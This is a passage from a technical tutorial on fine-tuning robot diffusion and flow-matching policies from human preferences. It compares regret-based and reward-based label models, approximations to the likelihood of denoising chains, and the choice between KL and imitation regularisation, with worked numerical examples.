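The normalising constant no longer has to cancel between the segments, because each advantage already has it subtracted. With advantages as the Bradley–Terry scores, the loss is

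$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(\rho\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^+_t\mid s^+_t)-\rho\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^-_t\mid s^-_t)\right)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can give later steps less weight, but Hejna and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments. Their MetaWorld policies were Gaussians of fixed width, so the log-probability of a recorded action is, up to constants, the negative squared distance between that action and the policy's. The loss then compares two sums of squared errors.

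With $\gamma=1$, this is also the preference loss of Shan and colleagues, before they add a forward KL term that penalises losing behaviour found in the data. The loss suits their MetaWorld experiments because the script labelled those segments by regret, although their derivation doesn't assume such labels. If the labels were based on summed rewards, the same loss would have the problem in the cup example.

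Hejna and colleagues also derive a version that uses log-ratios to a reference policy. It assumes people judge advantages relative to the reference, which might be reasonable if they see a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine much beyond it. The loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* is the special case in which both segments have one step and start in the same state. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses the multi-step version for diffusion and flow-matching policies.

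If people judge by this regret and answer unlimited comparisons, minimizing the loss recovers the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues add that with finite data, the learned policy is still optimal for *some* reward function. This second guarantee is weak, because every policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\rho\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

The entropy bonus also creates a bias when there are several good ways to act. In the table, the best policy splits its choice between the two ways of putting the cup down, so each has an advantage of $0.5\ln0.5\approx-0.35$. Steering left has no good alternative and an advantage of about −0.01. A user who finds both clips flawless would have no preference, but the loss implies that they would choose the steering clip 58% of the time. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the bias for each decision, but the biases can still add up over a long segment.

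The identity between advantage and log-probability is exact only for the optimal policy. When Hejna and colleagues prepared their labels, they estimated advantages from a trained agent in several ways that should have been equivalent, including from its log-probabilities, and the estimates disagreed. They chose a formula that uses the values of only the first and last states. If the outcome of each action is certain and $\gamma=1$, the values in between cancel:

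$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Under this formula, the choice between reward and regret doesn't matter if two attempts start in the same state and both run until the task is over. Their starting values are then equal and their final values are zero, so only the rewards differ. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) states the same conditions. Developers who can reset the robot to the same position and show complete attempts can therefore largely ignore this choice.

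### Whether people judge by reward or by regret

Researchers in reward learning usually assume that people compare the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this leaves out where a segment starts and ends. For example, in a task with a reward of −1 per step, two segments might each start five steps from the goal and last two steps, one heading straight for the goal and the other directly away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the reward-based model predicts no preference.

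The regret-based model gives the two clips different scores. Both start from a state with value −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. A second shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the second contains damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The models also differ on luck, since buying a lottery ticket that happens to win scores well under summed reward but counts as a bad decision under regret.

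Knox and colleagues also prove that preferences based on summed reward can fail to identify the right behaviour, even with unlimited data. For example, adding two points to every step of the goal-reaching task makes each step earn one point instead of losing one. The difference in summed reward between any two clips of equal length stays the same, and so do the preferences. But the best policy now avoids the goal to keep collecting points. Regret-based preferences would change, because different actions are now optimal.

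To find out what people do, the researchers recruited participants online to judge clips of a delivery van moving around a 10-by-10 grid. The participants first learned the rewards as amounts of money and drove the van themselves. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted their answers better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where a coin flip would give 0.69. On a typical answer, these losses correspond to assigning probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, respectively, to the person's choice. Neither model explained most of the variation.

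With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret-based model produced near-optimal policies more often than the reward-based model, while with larger sets both always did. The researchers had chosen some of the clips to help the reward-based model, which without those clips did worse than driving at random.

However, people can judge regret only if they know what good behaviour looks like, which is easier to work out on a grid with known prices. Someone watching a robot arm may not know whether a better grip was possible. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that their training and the labelling interface influence which one they judge. It would therefore make sense to ask annotators explicitly how well the robot acted given where it started.

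Hejna and colleagues tested their method on existing human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 answers per dataset. They first trained a predictor on the answers and used it to label many more pairs. On one hopping dataset, their method scored 109, against 89 for a method that learned a reward and then applied RL. On one walking dataset, it scored 48, against 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels didn't follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

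Mistaking regret for reward may do less harm in the two-stage method. If people judge by regret but engineers fit a reward network as if those people judged by summed reward, the network learns an approximation of the advantage, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Direct training on segments from different states lacks this protection when people judge by summed reward but the loss assumes regret.

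This mistake can occur in scripts too. Luu and colleagues score a robot's attempts by how far they have progressed through a demonstrated task, and this score never falls during an attempt. Summing this score over a clip would favour clips from late in the task, even if the arm did nothing. They instead use the progress at the end of the clip minus the progress just before it began. This difference resembles the change in state value in the regret formula and is zero if the arm does nothing.

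### Applying one label to every step

Contrastive preference learning sums the advantages in each segment before applying the logistic function, so it assumes only that the preferred segment was probably better in total. Vatsa and colleagues make a stronger assumption. Their basic loss compares two actions in the same state, but labelling every action would be too much work, so they collect one label per pair of trajectories. They then assume that each state and action in the preferred trajectory is likely to be better than the one at the same time step in the other. A pair of $T$-step trajectories therefore provides $T$ separate comparisons.

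This assumption fails whenever the better trajectory contains a mistake. Suppose the user prefers an attempt in which the arm gripped the cup clumsily but then passed the box on the left. Suppose also that this attempt scores one point lower than the other for the grip and three points higher for the pass. The differences sum to $-1+3=2$, which implies a preference probability of 0.88. The policy's ranking already matches the user's, so training hardly changes the policy.

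Treating the steps separately gives a probability of 0.95 for the pass and 0.27 for the grip. Because the weight of each comparison is one minus its probability, training pushes the policy about 15 times as strongly towards the clumsy grip as towards the left-hand pass.

The separate comparisons also bring back the normalising constant. After the first step, the two trajectories have usually reached different states, so its values no longer cancel as they did in the basic loss. For example, when one arm is beside the box and the other is still lifting its cup, the loss compares two actions that were never alternatives in the same state.

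## Computing likelihoods through the denoising process

The preference losses contain $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy. Developers have three main ways around this. They can use the denoising error as a stand-in, record the denoising chain that produced each action and use the probability of that chain, or build the policy from a network that outputs a density. The denoising-error method also has a version for flow-matching policies.

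An action's log-probability can be calculated exactly. A trained diffusion model can also generate actions without adding fresh noise along the way, by following a differential equation from the starting noise to the action. This process stretches or squeezes the probability around the path, and adding up that effect gives the action's log-probability. Lai and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that gradients can vanish or explode when training differentiates through the whole path. For a chunk of 16 actions with 7 numbers each, the exact sum needs 112 derivatives at every step of the path. The calculation must be done for both chunks in every pair and repeated after every update.

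### Using the denoising error

Wallace and colleagues derived this method, Diffusion-DPO, for image generators in 2023, and Shan and colleagues adapted it to robot policies. The derivation starts with a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ from the same state.

The derivation starts by giving the reward to the whole denoising chain $a^{0:K}$ instead of to the action alone. An action's reward is then the average over all the chains by which the policy could have reached it:

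$$r(s,a^0)=\mathbb{E}_{a^{1:K}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a^0,s)}\left[R(s,a^{0:K})\right]$$

This looks like a complication, but the probability of a complete chain is easy to compute because it involves no integral over unobserved steps. The argument that turned an action's reward into a log-ratio works for chains too:

$$R(s,a^{0:K})=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^{0:K}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{0:K}\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

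Both actions come from the same state, so $Z(s)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is the average log-ratio of the chains ending at $a^+$, minus the same average for $a^-$. Under both policies every chain starts from the same pure noise, so a chain's log-ratio is a sum over its denoising steps:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{0:K}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{0:K}\mid s)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)}$$

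The average is still hard to compute because it runs over chains that end at a given action, and the sampler can't produce those on demand. The derivation therefore replaces them with chains built in the opposite direction, by adding noise to the recorded action. This takes little computation, since the noising formula gives $a^k$ at any noise level in one step.

It also makes each step's log-ratio simple. If we know the clean action and its noisy version $a^k$, the slightly less noisy $a^{k-1}$ follows a Gaussian. Its centre comes from the sampler's own formula, with the true noise $\epsilon$ in place of the network's prediction. Averaging the log-ratio over this Gaussian gives

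$$-w_k\left(\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a^k,s,k)\right\|^2-\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(a^k,s,k)\right\|^2\right),\qquad w_k=\frac{(1-\alpha_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2\,\alpha_k(1-\bar\alpha_k)}$$

The log-ratio is positive when the policy predicts the noise better than the reference does.

Summing this over all $K$ steps would need $K$ evaluations of each network. Training instead picks one noise level at random and multiplies the result by $K$, which gives the right sum on average. However, the sum sits inside the function $-\log g$, and the average of a function generally differs from the function of the average. Because $-\log g$ is convex (it curves upward), Jensen's inequality tells us which is larger:

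$$-\log g\left(\mathbb{E}[x]\right)\le\mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x)\right]$$

Taking the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. Write $e_\theta$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the denoising errors of the policy and the reference, and combine $\beta$, $K$ and $w_k$ into one scale $B$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(-B\left[(e_\theta^+-e_{\text{ref}}^+)-(e_\theta^--e_{\text{ref}}^-)\right]\right)\right]$$

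The version that starts from an entropy term has no reference policy, so both $e_{\text{ref}}$ terms disappear. Shan and colleagues use this simpler preference term, with 50 denoising steps and a scale of 500. At that scale, a difference of 0.01 between the two errors changes the input to $g$ by 5.

Computing the loss for a pair of actions takes four network evaluations and no sampling, because the policy and the reference each run once on each noisy action. Both must receive the same noisy action, or the difference between their errors would mostly reflect the difference in noise. Lai and colleagues also add the same noise to the preferred and rejected actions, which reduces the variance of the estimate.

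Their textbook derivation ends with an even simpler loss, which drops $-\log g$ and minimises the weighted difference in errors directly. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly then have as much influence as the others, and the loss can decrease without bound as the error on the rejected sample grows.

### A worked example

Suppose the preferred action steers the arm left of the box and the rejected one steers it right. The scale is 10, and the errors for one draw of the noise are as follows.

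| | Policy error | Reference error | Policy minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Steer right (rejected) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The input to $g$, called the logit, is $-10\times(-0.06-0.02)=0.8$. The implied probability of preferring left is $g(0.8)=0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69\approx0.37$.

Without the reference, the logit is $-10\times(0.30-0.42)=1.2$, the probability 0.77 and the loss 0.26. The loss is lower because the pretrained policy's error was already 0.04 smaller on the left-hand action, and this version includes that difference as if training had produced it.

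In both versions, the next update lowers the policy's error on the left-hand action and raises it on the right-hand one. The weight on this update is the scale times one minus the implied probability, or about 3.1 with the reference and 2.3 without it. For a given draw, the reference errors are fixed, so they affect the update's size but not its direction.

### Where the approximation can fail

Jensen's inequality is the less worrying approximation, since lowering an upper bound also limits the quantity below it. The bound can be loose, though. If the logit is 4 at one noise level and −2 at another, the loss at the average logit of 1 is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 1.07. Training then pushes strongly to correct the negative logit, even though the chain as a whole already favours the preferred action. A large scale increases the loss from such disagreements.

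Replacing the policy's own chains with artificially noised ones is riskier, because this step gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Let $q$ be the noising process, and let $G_\theta(a)$ be the KL divergence between the chains that $q$ builds from $a$ and the chains by which the policy really reaches $a$. The average log-ratio under $q$ is then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+G_{\text{ref}}(a)-G_\theta(a)$$

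The preference loss should use the first term, and the other two are the error. The error is zero at the start of training because the policy equals the reference, but it can grow once the policy changes.

The rejected action is the greater concern because its denoising error can rise without limit, while the preferred action's error can't fall below zero. Training lowers this whole expression for $a^-$, which it can do by making the action less probable or by increasing $G_\theta(a^-)$. In the second case, the loss falls because the network gets worse at removing noise from recorded rightward passes, but the arm may still pass on the right as often as before.

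Shan and colleagues defend the replacement by arguing that the pretrained policy already reverses the noising process closely and that their regularisation keeps it from moving far during preference training. These arguments support the method near the pretrained policy, but they are weaker after long training or for actions that pretraining hardly covered, such as unusual human corrections. Vatsa and colleagues object that the approximation inevitably biases the estimate. The formula above supports this objection, but it also shows that the bias starts at zero, so how much it matters depends on how far training moves the policy.

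### Which noise levels should count most

With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used for images, the exact weight $w_k$ is about 0.5 at the least noisy level and 0.01 at the noisiest. Most preference methods use the same weight at every level, as ordinary diffusion training does. Equal weights emphasise the noisy levels more than the exact formula does. This may help in the example of the arm and the box, because the noisy steps determine which side the arm takes.

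In *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on equal weights for image generators. At a random noise level, their method has the network predict the finished image in one step and measures the squared error of that prediction. This error equals the denoising error multiplied by $(1-\bar\alpha_k)/\bar\alpha_k$, which becomes very large at high noise. For the noisier part of the chain, the method keeps running averages of how far the network's step probabilities differ from those of the noising process, and adds them to the logit as corrections.

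For pairs the policy already orders correctly, both changes push the logit into the flat part of $-\log g$ at the two ends of the chain, so training concentrates on the middle. The researchers make this argument without limiting it to such pairs, but for a wrongly ordered pair, $-\log g$ stays steep and the large factor makes the update stronger. The corrections have no gradient of their own, so, like the reference errors, they only change how much a pair counts.

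The results favour their method on images. On a measure of how well an image fits its text prompt, the original model scored 3.20, equal weighting 3.31, extra weight on the early steps 3.32, and their method 3.41. Leaving out the corrections reduced this to 3.39. But the evidence for focusing on the middle steps is weak. When Shi and colleagues trained only steps 200 to 700 of 1,000, the model scored 0.332, against 0.331 with all the steps (on the same measure, reported at a tenth of the scale). An action chunk is also far smaller than an image, so a robot policy may need a different weighting.

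### From one action to a segment

For segments, Luu and colleagues add up the error differences before applying $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(-\alpha K\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(e_{\theta,t}^+-e_{\text{ref},t}^+\right)-\sum_t\gamma^t\left(e_{\theta,t}^--e_{\text{ref},t}^-\right)\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scale, unrelated to the noise schedule's $\alpha_k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The loss is that of contrastive preference learning, with denoising errors in place of log-probabilities. Like that method, it therefore assumes that the labels reflect regret, and it additionally relies on the approximations above.

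Computing these likelihoods takes a lot of memory when a policy predicts chunks of 16 actions. The policy could predict a new chunk at every environment step, so a segment of 160 steps contains about 160 overlapping chunks, and training would have to keep the intermediate results for all of them in memory. Luu and colleagues score only every sixteenth step, which leaves 10 chunks that cover the segment without overlapping, and they report that training stays stable. This also seems closer to the sum that the theory requires, since each action counts once instead of up to 16 times.

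### Recording the chain that produced the action

If the policy generated the action itself, developers can save every partly denoised version along the way. The chain's probability is then a product of Gaussian probabilities, with no need to guess how the policy reached the action. For one recorded step, the log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)}=\frac{\left\|a^{k-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\right\|^2-\left\|a^{k-1}-\mu_\theta\right\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

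where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the centres of the next step under the two policies. Suppose the action is a single number, the recorded step went to 0.50, the reference's centre is 0.40, the policy's centre has moved to 0.45, and $\sigma_k=0.1$. The log-ratio is $(0.0100-0.0025)/0.02=0.375$, so this step is now about 1.45 times as probable as before.

This is again a difference of squared errors, but it compares each prediction with the step the sampler took instead of with noise added afterwards. Because the difference is divided by $\sigma_k^2$, a few nearly noiseless steps at the end of the chain could outweigh all the others. With $\sigma_k=0.01$ and the same centres, for example, the log-ratio would be 37.5.

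Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, developed D3PO, a method of this kind for images. They treat each denoising step as a decision. The state is the text prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The obvious loss would add up the log-ratios of all 20 to 50 steps and apply $g$ once to the sum. By their estimate, the gradients for the image at one step take about 6 GB of memory even with a memory-saving fine-tuning method, so the gradients for all the steps would take more than 100 GB.

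D3PO therefore applies the preference loss to each denoising step separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a_+^{k-1}\mid a_+^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_+^{k-1}\mid a_+^k,s)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a_-^{k-1}\mid a_-^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_-^{k-1}\mid a_-^k,s)}\right)\right]$$

For images, $s$ stands for the text prompt. The method assumes that if people prefer one finished image, every step that led to it was better than the corresponding step that led to the other. Yang and colleagues compare this to games in which a program rewards every move the winner made. The assumption multiplies the number of training examples by the number of steps, but it also reinforces any bad steps that led to the preferred image.

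The derivation also has a gap. Yang and colleagues generate the images for a prompt from the same starting noise, so the first step compares two actions in the same state. After that, the two chains contain different noisy images, so the normalising constant $Z$ no longer cancels. Their formula for the best policy omits $Z$, which hides the problem.

D3PO worked well on images. When human raters compared the results of four methods, they judged D3PO's images the best match for the text 55.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 11% for a model that only imitated the preferred images. However, Shi and colleagues report that applying the final label directly to images at an intermediate noise level gave a text-match score of 3.17, below the original model's 3.20. They suggest that a preference for the finished image may not extend to the whole denoising chain.

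A program can avoid the memory problem without this assumption, because the recorded $a^k$ are fixed inputs and no gradient has to pass from one denoising step to the next. It can first compute the total log-ratio, without storing gradients, to determine how strongly to update on the pair. It can then go through the steps again and add up their gradients one at a time. This needs memory for only a single step but takes an extra pass through the network.

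### Nesting the chain inside the robot's decisions

Because a robot policy runs a new chain at every environment step, Vatsa and colleagues combine the two levels in a unified decision process. At environment step $t$, it defines a larger state and a larger action:

$$s_t^+=(a_t^K,\,s_t),\qquad a_t^+=(a_t^{K-1},\,a_t^{K-2},\,\ldots,\,a_t^0)$$

(In this definition only, the plus sign marks the enlarged state and action, not a preferred one.) The state contains the starting noise as well as what the robot observes, and the action is the entire rest of the chain. The robot executes only $a_t^0$, so the reward depends only on $a_t^0$ and $s_t$. The environment then produces $s_{t+1}$, and a fresh draw of Gaussian noise provides $a_{t+1}^K$. The policy's probability for one such decision is

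$$\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(a_t^{k-1}\mid a_t^k,s_t)$$

Treating the whole denoising chain as the action removes the need for the intractable integral. The preference loss for two chains sums the $K$ log-ratios of each chain and applies $g$ once to the difference between the sums. Unlike D3PO's loss, it allows a poor denoising step in a good chain, as long as the total favours that chain. The loss still compares the environment steps of two trajectories one by one, so the clumsy-grip problem described earlier remains.

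Vatsa and colleagues say that this removes the approximation and reduces the bias, before they add a separate loss for wrong labels. The chain probability is exact, but many other chains end at almost the same action, and lowering the recorded chain's probability may not lower theirs as much. Training uses only the recorded chain, so it may take many pairs to make rightward passes rare in general.

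With the enlarged state, $Z$ cancels only if the two chains start from the same noise as well as the same robot observation, because otherwise they are not alternatives in the same state. Developers can normally arrange this only for the first chunk of two attempts, by resetting the robot and reusing the starting noise.

The method requires more computation than the denoising error but little storage. For a pair of Push-T episodes with 380 denoising steps each, scoring every step with both the policy and the reference takes 1,520 network evaluations. The denoising error takes 152, using one noise level for each of the 38 chunks. If the reference policy generated the chains, the program can save its log-probabilities during generation, which reduces the 1,520 evaluations to 760. Storing a chunk of 16 actions with 7 numbers each at all 11 stages, from pure noise to finished action, takes 1,232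 numbers.

### Why human demonstrations do not fit

Recordings of demonstrations and takeovers contain a person's movements but no denoising chain. Attempts by another kind of policy, such as the agent that recorded the MetaWorld episodes, also lack one. Developers could construct a chain by adding noise to the human action, but that brings back the approximation they wanted to avoid. In a pair made from a takeover, only the robot's rejected action can have a real chain.

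Chains from an older diffusion policy are still usable because the current policy can assign a probability to each recorded step, even though it would probably have taken different ones. The older policy must have used the same number of denoising steps and a compatible schedule, and the logs must contain the whole chain, not just the executed action.

The sampler also has to be random at each step. Many fast samplers add no noise after the start, so $\sigma_k=0$ and the starting noise determines the action. The Gaussian formula then divides by zero. In the unified decision process, such a policy would always take the same action in a given enlarged state, so there would be no two actions to compare. Developers who want recorded chains must therefore use a sampler with some randomness while collecting data, even if the finished robot runs a deterministic one.

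### Building a network that outputs a density

The last option is to change the network. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control*, propose bottleneck diffusion models, which output a single number $f_\theta(a^k,s,k)$ instead of a noise prediction. The noise prediction is then the gradient of this number with respect to the noisy action:

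$$\epsilon_\theta(a^k,s,k)=-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_{a^k}f_\theta(a^k,s,k)$$

This works because of a known property of diffusion models. The ideal noise prediction points away from more probable actions, and it equals $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$ times the gradient of the log-density of noisy actions. An ordinary network learns only this gradient, which is like knowing the slope everywhere on a hill but not the height. A bottleneck model learns a height whose slopes are right. Pretraining uses the usual denoising loss, and with a perfect fit

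$$f_\theta(a^k,s,k)=\log\pi_{\theta,k}(a^k\mid s)+C(s,k)$$

where $\pi_{\theta,k}$ is the distribution of the policy's actions after noising to level $k$. The constant $C$ is unknown, since adding the same amount to every height leaves the slopes unchanged. For two actions from the same state at the same noise level it cancels, and the preference loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(\beta\left[f_\theta(a_+^k,s,k)-f_{\text{ref}}(a_+^k,s,k)\right]-\beta\left[f_\theta(a_-^k,s,k)-f_{\text{ref}}(a_-^k,s,k)\right]\right)\right]$$

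The method needs only one forward pass per noisy action, and it accepts human actions because it doesn't need a denoising chain. But $C$ depends on the state, so it doesn't cancel when the loss compares clips from different states. The method therefore works better for takeovers in which both actions start from the same state than for random segments.

A developer also can't simply convert an existing diffusion policy, because the network needs this form from pretraining onward. Generating an action requires computing a gradient at every denoising step, and pretraining has to differentiate through that gradient, so both are slower.

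Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training reaches the intended policy for clean actions. Their proof that the noisy levels fit together into a proper diffusion process requires stricter conditions, including an ever larger number of candidate actions per state and $\beta=1$. Because a single preference pair has only two candidates, the noise levels may not fit together, and the sampler may not produce the distribution that $f_\theta$ describes for clean actions.

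Their main experiments don't use human preferences. A separately trained network estimates the long-term value of 16 candidate actions per state, and the policy learns from these estimates. Averaged over a set of simulated walking, maze and kitchen tasks, this method scored 83.7, slightly above the 82.1 of the best earlier method in the comparison. On the walking tasks, training with 1% of the value labels kept about 95% of the performance. Results were generally worse when the researchers replaced the values with a preference label marking only the best candidate. Those labels also came from the value network, and the policy chose single actions rather than chunks of actions. The experiments show that the density is useful for fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence about learning from human comparisons of robot movements.

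### The flow-matching version

For a flow-matching policy, let $z$ be Gaussian noise, $a$ the recorded action and $\tau$ a time between 0 and 1. Training mixes them as $a^\tau=(1-\tau)z+\tau a$ and asks the network to predict the velocity $a-z$. Its squared error is

$$\ell_\theta(s,a)=\left\|(a-z)-v_\theta(a^\tau,\tau,s)\right\|^2$$

Luu and colleagues put this velocity error where the diffusion loss has the denoising error:

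$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(-\alpha\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\ell_{\theta,t}^+-\ell_{\text{ref},t}^+\right)-\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\ell_{\theta,t}^--\ell_{\text{ref},t}^-\right)\right]\right)\right]$$

The earlier derivation doesn't carry over directly to flow-matching policies, because they usually generate actions deterministically and have no Gaussian steps. But since $a^\tau=z+\tau(a-z)$, any predicted velocity implies a predicted noise, $a^\tau-\tau v_\theta$, whose squared error is $\tau^2$ times the squared velocity error. The flow loss is therefore a denoising-error loss with different weights. At $\tau=0.1$, close to pure noise, the squared velocity error is 100 times the squared noise error. We should expect similar weaknesses, including errors on rejected behaviour that grow without making that behaviour rarer.

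Luu and colleagues also applied this loss to GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters and a flow-matching component that outputs the actions. They gave the policy and the reference the same noise and the same $\tau$. They also changed the formula by giving the rejected segment a quarter of the preferred segment's weight and clipping each step's term at 0.2. Both changes limit how much training can lower the loss by raising the rejected error, but the loss no longer matches the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

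The experiments used 5 demonstrations and 20 of the policy's own attempts for each of ten simulated tasks, with scripted labels based on progress. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% from imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts. So the velocity error can stand in for likelihood even in a large model, at least with these safeguards.

### Matching the method to the data

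The table assumes 10 denoising steps and a reference policy, and counts the network evaluations needed to score one preferred and one rejected chunk.

| Method | What replaces the likelihood | Usable data | Evaluations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error (Shan and colleagues, Luu and colleagues) | Error on artificially noised actions | Any recorded actions | 4, or 2 without a reference | Bias can grow as the policy moves |
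| Recorded chain, one loss per denoising step (Yang and colleagues) | Exact probability of each step | Chains from a diffusion policy with a random sampler | 40 | Treats every step of the preferred chain as better |
| Recorded chain, one loss per chunk (Vatsa and colleagues) | Exact probability of the chain | Chains from a diffusion policy with a random sampler | 40 | Sees one of many chains to the same action |
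| Bottleneck model (Chen and colleagues) | Density up to a constant | Actions from the same state | 4 | Needs a special network from the start |
| Velocity error (Luu and colleagues) | Error on a mixture of noise and action | Any recorded actions | 4 | Likely the same bias as the denoising error |

The best choice usually depends on where the pairs come from. If the preferred half comes from human takeovers, or the data are an old collection of trajectories, the denoising error or the velocity error is the practical option. If both halves come from the policy's own attempts, recorded chains avoid the artificial noising and are worth the extra computation when the policy uses few denoising steps. Developers who haven't decided should save the chains, since they take up little space and can't be reconstructed from a log of executed actions.

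## Choosing the regularisation: entropy, a reference policy or the training data

The denoising error is a reasonable stand-in for likelihood only while the policy stays close to its starting point, so training needs a constraint that keeps it there. The derivations use an entropy term or a reference policy, and developers can also keep training the policy to imitate recorded data. For diffusion policies, imitation works better than a reference policy, which helps less than its derivation suggests.

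### How the loss can fall while the policy gets worse

For the pair in which the arm should steer left of the box, with a scale of 10 and no reference, denoising errors of 0.30 on the left-hand action and 0.42 on the right-hand one give a loss of 0.26. If training moves the errors to 0.60 and 0.90, the loss falls to 0.05, although the network has become much worse at predicting the noise on both actions. If a higher error means a less likely action, both have become less likely.

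A reference policy doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two actions' errors, and any rise they share cancels out. With reference errors of 0.36 and 0.40, the same change cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.07.

When both recorded actions lose probability, it goes to actions that nobody recorded or compared. For the arm, these out-of-distribution actions may include driving into the box. The two errors also tend to rise together because, close to pure noise, the noisy versions of a leftward and a rightward action are almost identical, so a network can't get worse at one without getting worse at the other.

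Shan and colleagues tracked both errors while training policies for drawer opening and simulated walking. Without regularisation, the policies ordered more of the pairs correctly as training went on, but both errors rose far above their pretrained values. Wu and colleagues saw the same problem with a flow-matching policy on a real robot, even though their pairwise loss included a reference. The preferred chunk's score stayed above the rejected chunk's, but it fell below zero and eventually to the order of −100. The policy ended up further from the human corrections than before training. It packed cosmetics successfully in 13% of attempts, and in 5% when the objects lay in unfamiliar places.

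An obvious remedy is to add the average error to the loss. With weight 1, the original errors give 0.26 + 0.36 = 0.62 and the inflated ones 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80, so training no longer gains by making both worse. The penalty also sets a limit on the rejected error. Write the combined loss for one pair as

$$-\log g\left(B\,[e^--e^+]\right)+\mu\,\frac{e^++e^-}{2}$$

where $B$ is the scale and $\mu$ the weight of the penalty. Raising $e^-$ slightly lowers the preference term at a rate of $B(1-p)$, where $p$ is the implied preference probability, and raises the penalty at a rate of $\mu/2$. The two balance at $p=1-\mu/2B$. With $B=10$ and $\mu=1$, that is a probability of 0.95 and an error gap of 0.29.

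### What each divergence penalises

The reverse KL and the forward KL both measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference, but they are sensitive to different changes. Suppose the pretrained policy uses the two routes equally often and hits the box once in 1,000 attempts. After training, one policy goes left almost every time, while another still uses both routes but hits the box once in five attempts.

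| Policy | Left | Right | Into the box | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost always left | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Often hits the box | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The reverse KL is an average over the trained policy's actions, so it is large when the policy often does something that the reference almost never does. It stays small if the policy drops one of two routes that the reference uses. Researchers call this behaviour mode-seeking, because a policy under this penalty can settle on one peak of the reference distribution. The forward KL averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reference's actions. It is large when the policy stops doing something that the reference often does, but rises little when the policy makes mistakes that the reference doesn't, and the resulting behaviour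 is called mass-covering.

Judging by the table, a user who wants the arm to keep left and avoid the box should choose the reverse KL. Shan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the forward KL is better at preventing out-of-distribution actions in diffusion policies, because of what training can compute. A reverse KL penalty can discourage the collisions only if it is computed on actions sampled from the policy as it changes, but direct preference training uses only recorded actions. The reference's errors on those actions are fixed, so they can change only the size of an update. The forward KL needs only recorded actions, so training can follow its gradient directly.

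The reference-based derivation guarantees a policy regularised by the reverse KL only at the minimum of the loss, with exact probabilities and many answers to each comparison. If the dataset contains one answer per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however large $\beta$ is. A larger $\beta$ only makes the gradient fade after a smaller change in the policy.

### Forward KL as continued imitation

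Shan and colleagues start from the objective

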